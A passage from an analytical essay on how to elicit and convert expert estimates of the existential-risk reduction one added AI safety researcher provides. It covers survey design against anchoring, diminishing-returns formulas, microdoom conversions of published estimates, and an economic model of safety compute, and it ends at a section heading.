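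Even an example in the instructions can anchor experts' answers. The model question given earlier uses a fall from 40% to 30%, with a note that the numbers are only illustrative. That note probably does little good, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants were anchored by a number they could see came from a wheel.

### A procedure for asking

Any survey form has to use some scale and some order, so some anchors will remain, but an organiser can leave out unnecessary numbers, vary the necessary ones and measure how much they affect the answers.

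The doubling question is easier than the one-person question, so respondents should answer it first, before they see anything measured in millionths. Their doubling answers will then partly influence their one-person answers, but that is better than the reverse. If the sample is large enough, the organiser can give a random quarter of respondents the opposite order and check whether it changes the answers.

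**The low and high bounds should come before the best guess.** A respondent who writes a best guess first will often set the bounds too close to it. The organiser should instead ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess, and finally how confident the respondent is that the truth lies between the bounds. For the effect of doubling the number of researchers, a person might answer −12%, +2% and −3%, with 80% confidence. The positive upper bound means this person thinks added researchers could plausibly raise the risk.

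For the one-person question, a reader of the institute's plans suggested first asking whether the answer lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrowing the range. This avoids relying on what respondents know about lightning. But people may treat the middle of the list as the sensible answer, so the list should extend well beyond what anyone is likely to choose.

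If respondents do see **reference events**, some should be much more likely than any plausible answer and some much less likely. The table lists US events that could be used, with annual risks from *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues.

| Event | Probability | Chances in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Dying in a car accident, over a lifetime | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
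| Dying from a bee or wasp sting | about 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Dying from lightning, over a lifetime | 1 in 300,000 | 3.3 |
| Dying in a terrorist attack, in one year (1970 to 2007) | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.29 |
| Dying in a flood, in one year | 1 in 8 million | 0.13 |
| A random newborn becoming president | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

The last column can be read as microdooms. If a respondent says that one researcher averts nine microdooms, that means the researcher is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than a given American is to die from lightning, but less likely than a given American is to die from a sting. A respondent who finds this absurd should reconsider the estimate, though it may not seem absurd to someone who thinks that a catastrophe is fairly likely and that only about a thousand people are working to prevent it.

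The public survey suggests that reference events themselves anchor answers, so the organiser should give different respondents lists that end at different points. If answers shift with where the list ends, the organiser has learned little more than that respondents think the number is small.

The organiser could randomly assign half the respondents to answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", showing both groups the same examples or none. If the two medians differ by a factor of two, the organiser can simply report both. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, the organiser should report that difference before giving any estimate. A panel of ten is too small to split, because two groups of five could easily differ by chance. Each member can instead answer in both formats a week apart, with half starting with percentages, and then explain any large difference between their two answers.

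**Panel members should answer privately before any discussion.** Once one member has said "about 5%", everyone else has an anchor. In an estimate-discuss-estimate protocol, members first answer alone. They then see the group's answers without names, discuss the reasons, and answer again in private, so that they can change their minds or refuse to without losing face. The approach goes back to the Delphi method, developed by RAND researchers in the 1950s, in which participants exchange anonymous written comments over several rounds. A newer version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets participants talk to one another with a facilitator's help.

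The 2022 tournament was a long exercise of this kind, and it brought participants' views together less than its organisers had hoped. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger was reluctant to put much weight on this change, because news about AI may have influenced people during those months and many participants had dropped out (51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters).

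Some of the trouble was practical. Participants discussed 59 questions by typing comments on a website, often under anonymous usernames, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject. Several would have preferred smaller teams and live calls. But better conversation may not produce agreement. The institute later brought together 22 people in two groups, one of which put the risk of extinction from AI at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly changed.

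Discussion is still worthwhile because it catches mistakes. Karger saw participants point out a fact that someone had forgotten, and that person accepted the correction. The doubling question is intricate, so members may find that one of them left out governance work or assumed the new researchers would arrive all at once. An afternoon is probably enough to find such mistakes, and the organiser shouldn't consider the discussion a failure if the estimates remain far apart.

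It helps to check each person's answers against one another, because a computer can immediately flag simple errors. A participant in the tournament remembered people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 people would be born in the entire future.

Other contradictions only appear after some arithmetic. Suppose a respondent says that one researcher lowers the risk by one in 1,000. If 1,100 people each did that, they would remove 110 percentage points of risk, which is impossible. The answer could be right only if returns diminished very steeply. Another respondent might give a baseline risk of 10%, a 4% relative reduction from doubling the field, and a reduction of one in a million (one microdoom) from a single researcher. The first two answers imply an average of about 3.6 microdooms per added researcher, 3.6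 times the direct answer. Both figures could be correct, but if returns diminish, the next researcher should reduce the risk by more than the average.

The organiser should show respondents what their answers imply and let them decide which to change. In an example from the reader who suggested asking in steps, a respondent puts the existential risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The organiser could tell them, "You think natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk." Many people would then want to revise one of the numbers.

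Some evidence links consistency with accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, notes earlier findings that giving more weight to people whose probabilities are consistent can make a combined judgment more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) describes a statistical method that adjusts a person's answers until they obey the rules of probability, which can also make them more accurate. For this question, it seems better to ask the respondent about inconsistent answers, because a formula can't distinguish a considered answer from a throwaway. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone who believes that safety research is useless can answer zero every time without contradiction.

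Respondents who answer zero should also be asked how likely it is that their reasoning is wrong. A respondent who is 99% sure that doubling the number of researchers would achieve nothing, but thinks it would remove 10% of the risk if they are mistaken, expects a reduction of 0.1%. That looks much like zero on a form, but a funder who thinks the baseline risk is large may still find it worth paying for.

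### Paying people to predict each other

All of this relies on respondents making an effort, and they have little reason to. Organisers of ordinary forecasting contests pay for accuracy once events have settled the questions, but no event will ever settle this one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore propose, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, supplementing the usual accuracy scores with measures based on other people's judgments.

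*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one such measure, called reciprocal scoring. An organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer well, their best way to win is to work out the true answer themselves.

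They tested this on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for coming closest to what happened, a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third in a random draw. The first two groups did about equally well on the main measure, and both beat the third. On another measure, which took account of each person's whole range of values, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against reality.

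The paper's other experiment is closer to the question about safety researchers. Two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first as things stood and then under various policies, each taking effect immediately across the country. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the policy's effect. The word "immediately" serves the same purpose as the bequest in the model question. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad, so without that word, a forecaster who believes masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one.

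The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for agreeing. Karger and Monrad's paper illustrates this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could win by agreeing on 500 million after serious work, but also by all writing 100 million after a quick search, or by all writing zero. If everyone knows that Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie have to do it too, but this assumes that people who work hard on the question will arrive at the same answer, and on AI risk they plainly don't.

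Inside knowledge is another problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But much of what safety researchers know about why projects failed was never written down, so even a large team of outsiders won't find it by searching. The scheme would then reward the researchers for leaving this knowledge out of their forecasts, even though it is the reason to ask them.

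A well-known number makes this problem worse. Suppose a safety researcher believes that a doubling would remove 20% of the risk, but expects most of the other group to have seen the 5% in Hazem's calculator. The researcher maximises the prize by writing 5%. If everyone reasons this way, the answers cluster around 5%, and the organiser might mistake the cluster for a consensus. Karger and colleagues did not have this problem in their COVID-19 test, where participants could look up recent data and the outcomes were known within weeks.

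The organisers of the 2022 tournament sensibly asked for both. For the long-range questions, participants gave their own beliefs without payment and separately predicted, for money, what the superforecasters and the experts would say. People who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This could mean that the lower estimates are more accurate, but it could also reflect superforecasters' familiarity with each other's views. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

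For the doubling question, the predictions would be most useful for testing whether the groups understand each other. Safety researchers and superforecasters could each predict the other group's median. If both predict well and the groups still disagree, the disagreement is probably not a misunderstanding. If safety researchers expect the superforecasters' median to be 5% and it is 0.5%, the next discussion should be about that gap.

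## From the effect of a doubling to the effect of one person

Suppose a panel agrees that doubling the safety field would remove 5% of the baseline risk. A graduate choosing a career still needs to know how much one additional person would reduce the risk. Dividing that 5% by the number of people added assumes that every newcomer is equally useful. If returns diminish, the first newcomer contributes more than the last, because the field takes up its most promising neglected projects first. Accounting for this requires a curve that relates the size of the field to the risk.

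### The formula

The simplest assumption is that every doubling removes the same share *d* of the risk that remains. Write N₀ for the present size of the field and R₀ for the baseline risk. One doubling leaves a risk of R₀(1 − d), and two leave R₀(1 − d)². A field of N people is log₂(N/N₀) doublings away from the present one, so

R(N) = R₀ × (N/N₀)^(−k), where k = −log₂(1 − d)

The slope of this curve at the present size gives the effect of one more person:

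reduction from one added person ≈ R₀ × k / N₀

With a baseline risk of 25%, a 5% reduction per doubling and 1,100 people, k is about 0.074. One added person then averts 0.25 × 0.074 / 1,100, or about 17 microdooms. Dividing the effect of a doubling equally among the 1,100 newcomers gives 0.25 × 0.05 / 1,100, or about 11. This figure is lower because it averages over all the newcomers, whose effect falls from about 17 microdooms for the first to about 8 for the 1,100th.

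The table repeats the calculation for other answers. Its lower baseline, 0.38%, is the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI.

| Reduction per doubling (d) | k | Simple division, 25% baseline | One added person, 25% baseline | One added person, 0.38% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 11 | 17 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.152 | 23 | 35 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.322 | 45 | 73 | 1.1 |

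*The last three columns are in microdooms.*

For small reductions, the next person reduces risk by about 1.44 times as much as the average newcomer. The formula also works when growth is harmful. If a doubling would raise a 25% risk by 5%, k is negative and one more person adds about 16 microdooms.

Other curves would give other ratios. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* considers curves where the value of the next dollar is proportional to E^(−η), where E is total spending and η sets how fast returns diminish. It shows that these curves arise when opportunities follow a power law, with very few excellent ones and many poor ones, and funders take the best first. The post reports that the funder Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for donations to GiveWell's charities and by default treats returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic (η = 1).

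If a doubling reduces the risk by 1.25 percentage points in total, the next person averts 11 microdooms with no diminishing returns, 13 with η = 0.375, 16 with η = 1 and 23 with η = 2. For a given estimate of a doubling's effect, the choice among these curves therefore changes the result for one person by about a factor of two. Respondents disagree by much more than that about the baseline and the effect of a doubling.

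### Headcount or years of work

The 2022 forum comment that suggested 5–10% was about cumulative effort. Replacing N₀ with the total number of researcher-years gives the value of one more year of work. If the field will have done 15,000 researcher-years by the time dangerous systems arrive, the total in Hazem's calculator, an extra year averts 0.25 × 0.074 / 15,000, or about 1.2 microdooms. At that rate, a person would have to work for nearly 14 years to avert the 17 microdooms calculated for one person in the headcount version.

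The total in the formula should include work still to come. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses all the work that people will have done before they need the solution. Someone could easily enter only the work done so far, say 4,000 researcher-years, and get 4.6 microdooms per year, almost four times as much as the full total gives.

The higher figure would be right if work today caused more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that a field grows by building on itself, so that adding 1% to all the work done so far makes the total permanently 1% higher. An extra year of work now therefore leads to several more years of work later. He thought both models were unrealistic and expected the truth to be somewhere between them. For the graduate, that means between 1.2 and 4.6 microdooms per year, depending on how much their work would attract or train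 other people.

Uncertainty about the deadline also raises the figure, because an extra researcher-year matters more when there are few others. Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive after 6,000 researcher-years or after 24,000, with the same risk either way. The average total is 15,000, but an extra year reduces the risk by 3.1 microdooms in the early case and 0.8 in the late one, an average of 1.9.

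The headcount version has a similar problem. When the question is about doubling the field at every date, the number of added researchers grows with the field, so one extra person today becomes about three by the time the field has tripled. With 20% annual growth over seven years, that adds up to 13 extra researcher-years. A graduate who joins now and stays supplies seven, so the estimate of 17 microdooms should fall to about nine.

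### How many people there are

The estimated effect of one person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, which is also an estimate. The latest full count, from September 2025, lists 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time equivalents and 45 non-technical organisations with 489. Of the technical organisations, 68 were still active, with 620 full-time equivalents. The author found the organisations using Google and an AI research tool, and called the staff figures intuitive guesses.

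Readers found that the count was too high for some organisations and too low for others. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The count included 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, however, put its technical staff at 18, not 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The count also missed Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and suggested describing the result as the number of people at AI safety organisations.

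The number of safety staff at the large companies is especially uncertain. Olson (2026) had only a rough estimate in March, and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The growth rates fitted to the count were 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. If growth has continued at those rates, the field now has about 1,400 people, and the estimate of 17 microdooms falls to 13. If the original count also missed half the people in the field, the true figure is near 2,800 and the estimate falls to about 7 microdooms. An organiser can avoid part of this problem by telling respondents the field's size before asking them to imagine it doubled. Otherwise one respondent may picture 1,000 newcomers and another 5,000, and no single N₀ will convert both answers correctly.

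### The microdoom model

One forum post applied a logarithmic curve directly to careers. It assumed that the field had 350 people, that its ideal size was 100,000, and that growing from nothing to the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Under these assumptions, one additional career averts 49 microdooms.

A curve that starts from zero at one person reproduces the result:

reduction with N people = 20 points × ln N / ln 100,000

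Going from 350 to 351 people lowers the risk by 20 × ln(351/350) / ln 100,000 = 0.00496 percentage points, or 49.6 microdooms, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Growing from one person to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so each doubling lowers the risk by 20 / 16.6, or 1.2 percentage points. From a baseline of 25%, that is a relative reduction of 4.8%, almost exactly Hazem's default. The agreement is probably a coincidence of round numbers, since the post gives no evidence for its 20 points or its ideal size.

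On this curve, the first 350 people provide about half of the 20 points, an average of 290 microdooms each. The next person provides 49, about a sixth of that average. If the 20 points are instead the gain still available between 350 and 100,000 people, each doubling is worth 2.5 points and the next person about 100 microdooms, so a small ambiguity about where the curve begins doubles the estimate. Updating the size of the field from 350 to 1,100 people lowers the original estimate from 49 microdooms to 16.

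The post's second model describes how much existing researchers differ in their effect. It assumes that the 350 people already lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect, following a Pareto distribution. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile, with 269, is below the mean. These figures divide up the field's existing effect, so they don't give the effect of adding anyone. But they show that "one person" in any of these formulas means an average newcomer, and that most newcomers may achieve much less. The author called the models extremely naive and noted that they assume a total risk above 20%.

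### Taylor's question about halving the field

Jordan Taylor's correction estimates the effect of one more researcher by asking about halving the field instead of doubling it. The answer determines how quickly each successive researcher's contribution shrinks. Taylor's spreadsheet then adds up the contribution over the interval from the last current researcher to the next one.

The reasoning can be written out as follows. Let the *n*th person contribute in proportion to e^(−λn), and let *h* be the share of the field's effect that half the field would achieve. Adding up the contributions gives h = 1 / (1 + u), where u = e^(−λN/2), so u = (1 − h)/h. The next person's contribution, as a multiple of the average, is

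−2 ln(u) × u² / (1 − u²)

| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Next person, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% |

If 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting a disaster, each person contributes an average of 100 in a million to that chance. But if 500 people would have an 8% chance, adding one more person to the 1,000 would raise the chance by only about 18 in a million.

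People may find halving easier to judge than doubling, because they can go through today's projects and ask which losses would matter. But their answer depends on which half they imagine losing. Losing a random half would do far more damage than losing the half that funders like least, so a respondent who imagines the second will give a high *h*, which implies a low value for the next person. Exponential decay also assigns less value to added people than the earlier curves do. If *h* is 80%, doubling the field would add only about 6% to what it had achieved so far.

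### Objections to a smooth curve

**The work may achieve nothing until it passes a threshold.** If making AI safe takes 3,000 people and the field has 1,100, the next person changes nothing, and the smooth curve overestimates their effect. Similarly, raising spending on COVID-19 vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced and distributed a vaccine, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large difference.

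In a 2014 essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt accepts the threshold and reaches a smooth curve anyway. He treats a problem as completely unsolved until people have spent some amount of effort D on it, and completely solved afterwards. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. If D is equally likely to fall in any doubling up to some upper limit *y*, and the field has spent *z* without success, then

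chance that the next doubling solves the problem = ln 2 / ln(y/z)

Someone who is sure that a thousand times the present effort would be enough should therefore expect a 10% chance of success from the next doubling. Someone who expects a 5% chance is spreading the difficulty over a factor of about a million. If D instead follows a Pareto distribution, the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is α/z, where α describes how thick the distribution's tail is. Multiplying this by the baseline risk gives the formula for one added person, with α in place of k.

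So the 17 microdooms can represent a tiny chance that the newcomer supplies the last piece of a solution. Most likely, the newcomer will make no difference. But the argument only applies when we don't know how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt points out that the Pareto version treats every problem as solvable and always leaves some chance of success in the next minute. Anyone with good reason to think that alignment is impossible, or that the field is nowhere near the effort it needs, should rely on that knowledge instead of the curve.

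A field also contains many problems, and some of them are valuable on their own. Cotton-Barratt shows that if the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several factors of ten, and the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, each doubling of effort yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, cites evidence of this pattern from drug approvals and the history of research, among other cases. He warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety may still be near its beginning.

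Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the returns to research in a neighbouring field, AI software. It compares the speed of progress with the growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and finds that progress has probably grown faster than the effort needed to sustain it. This doesn't carry over to safety, because nobody can measure how close alignment is to a solution the way they can measure improvements in software.

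Some work cannot be done in parallel, so adding people to it brings the solution forward very little. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* models a researcher's effect as faster progress, so it doesn't need to count researchers. The user estimates when dangerous AI might arrive, when alignment might be solved, how much of the field's progress comes from one organisation, and how much the researcher speeds that organisation up. The researcher makes a difference if the solution would otherwise have arrived just too late.

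Suppose an organisation supplies 2% of the field's progress and a new researcher makes the organisation 1% faster. The field then moves 0.02% faster, and over ten years the solution arrives about 18 hours earlier. If there is a 3% chance per year that advanced AI arrives around then, and a 50% chance that it would be catastrophic without the solution, the researcher averts about 30 microdooms. If half the delay comes from steps that nobody can speed up, the figure falls to 15. These inputs are invented, but the method lets a respondent specify how much of the work must wait for earlier steps. Its main weakness is that it treats progress towards advanced AI and progress in alignment as independent, when the same discoveries often contribute to both.

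**Early work may be worth more than late work.** The basic formula values every researcher-year before the deadline equally. A reader of the 2015 calculator objected to this, and Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate part of the effect in a technical report that year. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute how much more work safety would eventually receive if AI came in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20. Five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, with a median of 10. Although they thought early arrival much less likely, the medians implied that extra work aimed at it was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later arrival. Including the later work that early work attracts reversed the ranking, making work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable. The correction for timing could therefore go either way, depending on whether a newcomer mainly does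 research or helps the field grow.

### The published estimates in one unit

The final table converts the published estimates into microdooms per researcher-year to avoid guessing how long a career lasts. If a source gives only a relative reduction in risk, the conversion assumes a baseline risk of 25%. If a source doesn't give an amount of work, the conversion assumes 15,000 researcher-years. Doubling the assumed amount of work would halve every figure that relies on it.

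The highest figures are averages over a whole effort, so if returns diminish, the next researcher would achieve less than the average. The estimates stated per doubling or per thousandfold increase range from 0.1 to 2.5 when put on the same baseline. Hazem's published default is below that range only because of the mistaken 0.75%.

| Source | What it gives | Assumptions added in the conversion | Microdooms per researcher-year |
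|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | A year of alignment research removes about one percentage point | The field has 400 people, its estimated size at the time; average effect | 25 |
| Shah, after his revision | 15% risk without further longtermist effort, 9% with it | That effort comes to 15,000 researcher-years; average effect | 4 |
| Christiano, 2019 | A thousand people over 20 years save 5% of the future's expected value | Lost value counts as probability of catastrophe; average effect | 2.5 |
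| Comment on Taylor's post, 2022 | 5–10% relative reduction per doubling of cumulative effort | 25% baseline; 15,000 researcher-years | 1.2–2.5 |
| Taylor, 2022, 10% column | The community averts 10% of the disasters that would otherwise happen | 25% risk remains after its work; 15,000 researcher-years; average effect, without the halving correction | 1.9 |
| Microdoom model | 1.2 percentage points per doubling of the field | The same gain applies to a doubling of cumulative effort; 15,000 researcher-years | 1.2 |
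| Hazem, 2026, corrected baseline | 5% per doubling, 25% baseline | None beyond his own 15,000 researcher-years; nobody else would have done the work | 1.2 |
| Sceptic, 2023, revised answer | 20% relative reduction from a thousandfold increase | Equal share per doubling; 25% baseline; 15,000 researcher-years | 0.5 |
| Sceptic, 2023, first answer | 5% relative reduction from a thousandfold increase | As for the revised answer | 0.1 |
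| Hazem, 2026, as published | 5% per doubling, 0.75% baseline | As for his corrected figure | 0.04 |

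## Deriving the answer from easier questions

The conversions so far start from somebody's guess about what a larger safety field would achieve. An organiser can instead ask respondents about something they know better and calculate the rest. A specialist in detecting deception by AI models may have no view on the effect of doubling the whole field, but a good idea of what $10 million would achieve in her own area. A biosecurity expert may know which attacks a screening rule would stop.

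Researchers have asked experts about extra money, different levels of safety effort, and specific safeguards, but not about added researchers. Estimating the effect per added researcher from any of these answers therefore requires at least one further assumption, which the experts did not judge.

### Ratings of extra money

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of technical research reduce risk most per extra dollar. The project came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team divided the field into 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mainly people who had written important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 rated at least one area.

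Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

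The table shows five of the areas. The last column repeats the multiplication with the same answers numbered from 0 to 4.

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise score | Score on a 0–4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 13.00 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 11.82 |
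| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 10.00 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 | 10.05 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 6.56 |

The third and fourth areas swap places when the numbering changes, although nobody's opinion has changed. A product of two amounts, such as price and quantity, doesn't have this problem because zero means none of the thing. The numbers on an agreement scale only show the order of the answers. The scores can sort areas into better and worse prospects, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the risk reduction of a score of 10.

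The ratings also hide the sizes that a funder needs. Someone who thinks that solving an area would remove 5% of the risk and someone who thinks it would remove 50% may both strongly agree that the reduction is significant. The two statements don't fit together either, because $10 million could buy measurable advances in an area and still leave its core challenges unsolved. To get a probability, the survey would have to ask for numbers that multiply properly:

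absolute reduction = baseline risk × share of the risk removed if the area is solved × increase in the chance of solving it

Suppose the baseline risk is 25%, solving an area would remove 4% of that risk, and $10 million would raise the chance of solving it by five percentage points. The money would then avert 500 microdooms, which is a 0.05 percentage point reduction in risk. These inputs are invented, but a specialist could at least dispute each one separately. The questions would also have to cover a different outcome, since an accident that kills 100 people is far from an AI catastrophe, and research that prevents one may do little to prevent the other.

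A figure per researcher also depends on how many people the money pays for. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $10 million buys 33 researcher-years and each averts 15 microdooms. If each researcher also uses $600,000 of AI a year, as the median OpenAI researcher does, the money buys only 11 researcher-years and each averts 45. Dividing equally assumes every dollar in the grant reduces risk by the same amount. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas, several of them in computer security, that respondents considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million. They concluded that these areas probably need larger programmes over several years. In such an area, the first ten researchers might achieve almost nothing unless another hundred followed.

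The samples were very small. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, an average of about five per area. The team dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, and the 15 it ranked as most promising had between 3 and 16 each. The top area's perfect importance score came from only three people. If a fourth had given it a 3, it would have fallen from first place to joint fourth.

Respondents also rated the areas they knew, which were presumably often the areas they worked in. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but we would also expect it if researchers think well of their own subjects. Respondents could not indicate on the form that research would do harm, although one worried that work in the top-ranked area could speed up dangerous capabilities and cancel its safety benefits.

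### Comparing projects in pairs

Asking how many times more valuable one project is than another avoids the problem with agreement scales. If a respondent says project A is worth three times as much as B, and B ten times as much as C, then A should be worth 30 times as much as C. The organiser can check this by asking the respondent to compare A and C directly. Linking 105 areas takes only 104 of the 5,460 possible comparisons, and any further comparisons test consistency.

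In 2022 Nuño Sempere tried this with six researchers from the effective altruism movement, who compared 15 very different research documents. Their answers varied greatly, and the same person could give quite different answers when he posed similar comparisons in different ways. These people evaluated research as part of their work, and the documents already existed, so comparisons between projects that nobody has started would probably be even less consistent.

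Comparisons between projects give only ratios. To turn them into microdooms, somebody has to put an absolute value on at least one project, and an error in that value carries over to all the others. If the reference project is estimated to have averted ten microdooms but averted only one, every estimate is ten times too high. A figure for an added researcher also requires assuming that new people will do projects like the ones in the comparison, but past projects that people remember are probably better than the average new one.

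Even without an absolute value, the ratios could help funders decide what to fund. A safety researcher could compare ten new people in her own area with ten in another, or with ten more people working on pandemic preparedness. The last comparison is close to the choice a foundation faces, but few people know both fields well enough to make it.

### Trading money for risk

In 2021, an EA Forum user asked readers how much money they would give up to avoid a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. Grantmakers may find this question natural because they regularly decide whether something is worth its price. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points is 100 microdooms, so someone who would pay at most $300 million for it values a microdoom at $3 million.

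The answer is a price, and it says nothing directly about what research achieves. It does give a break-even point:

break-even effect of a researcher-year = cost of a researcher-year / price of a microdoom

At $300,000 a year and $3 million per microdoom, a researcher has to avert 0.1 microdooms a year to be worth paying for. All but two of the converted estimates in the previous section are above that. The exceptions are the 2023 sceptic's first answer, which is at the threshold, and Hazem's figure with the mistaken baseline.

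The same arithmetic can show what a funder believes. If a foundation rejects anything costing more than $3 million per microdoom but pays for safety researchers at $300,000 a year, it must think that each averts at least 0.1 microdooms a year, assuming it applies its price consistently and funds the researchers only to reduce existential risk. A respondent's price may also depend on what they think it costs to avert a microdoom. Someone who believes that research can do so for $100,000 has no reason to offer $3 million, so a low price can come from optimism about research as well as from indifference to the risk.

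### Risk at different levels of safety effort

Asking how high the risk would be under different amounts of safety work comes closer to the doubling question. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how to calculate the productivity of safety research from two such judgments. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The model requires a number for how much safety work reduces the risk, and there are no data from which to estimate it.

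Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and Gan estimates a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control over AI. The estimate falls to 40% if development first pauses for 12 months while safety research continues as usual.

The calculation uses cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. Probabilities don't add up neatly, because a catastrophe can only happen if it hasn't happened already. If P is the probability of catastrophe, the cumulative hazard is

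H = −ln(1 − P)

A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386, and 40% corresponds to 0.511. The pause therefore has to remove about 63% of the hazard.

In the model, each month of ordinary safety work reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. Write σ for the productivity of safety research, so that 12 months of it multiply later hazard by e^(−12σ). The pause also carries some risk of its own, because the company still has its existing AI systems. If h is the hazard per month at that early stage, the judgments require that

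(h/σ) × (1 − e^(−12σ)) + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause, and the second is what remains of the original hazard afterwards. Gan's other assumptions make h about 0.0024, and the equation then gives σ = 0.086, so each month of safety work removes about 8% of the hazard still to come. Over 12 months, this cuts the original hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds 0.018, which gives the required total of 0.511.

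To connect this to the amount of safety research, Gan also assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% then speeds up learning by about a fifth. If the extra computing power is diverted from serving customers, so that AI advances on the same schedule as before, the risk in the model is about 65% instead of 75%.

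That is a relative reduction of 13%, somewhat above the 5–10% in the 2022 forum comment. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, with the pause removing the same share of the hazard. Doubling safety's computing power then lowers the risk to just under 20%, a relative reduction of 22%. The doubling removes about 24% of the hazard in both cases, but the relative reduction in risk is smaller when the starting risk is high, because a world that escapes one disaster is then likely to suffer another.

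The model also relates the reduction in risk to the services customers lose. If they lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, the best plan that takes computing power only from them lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. But Gan measures services with an index rather than in dollars, so nobody can divide this loss by a researcher's salary.

The result depends heavily on the second judgment. σ would be 0.117 if the pause lowered the risk to 30%, but 0.060 if the pause lowered it only to 50%. Gan points out that reproducing the two judgments does not confirm the model, since σ was chosen to fit them.

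### Where the 75% and 40% came from

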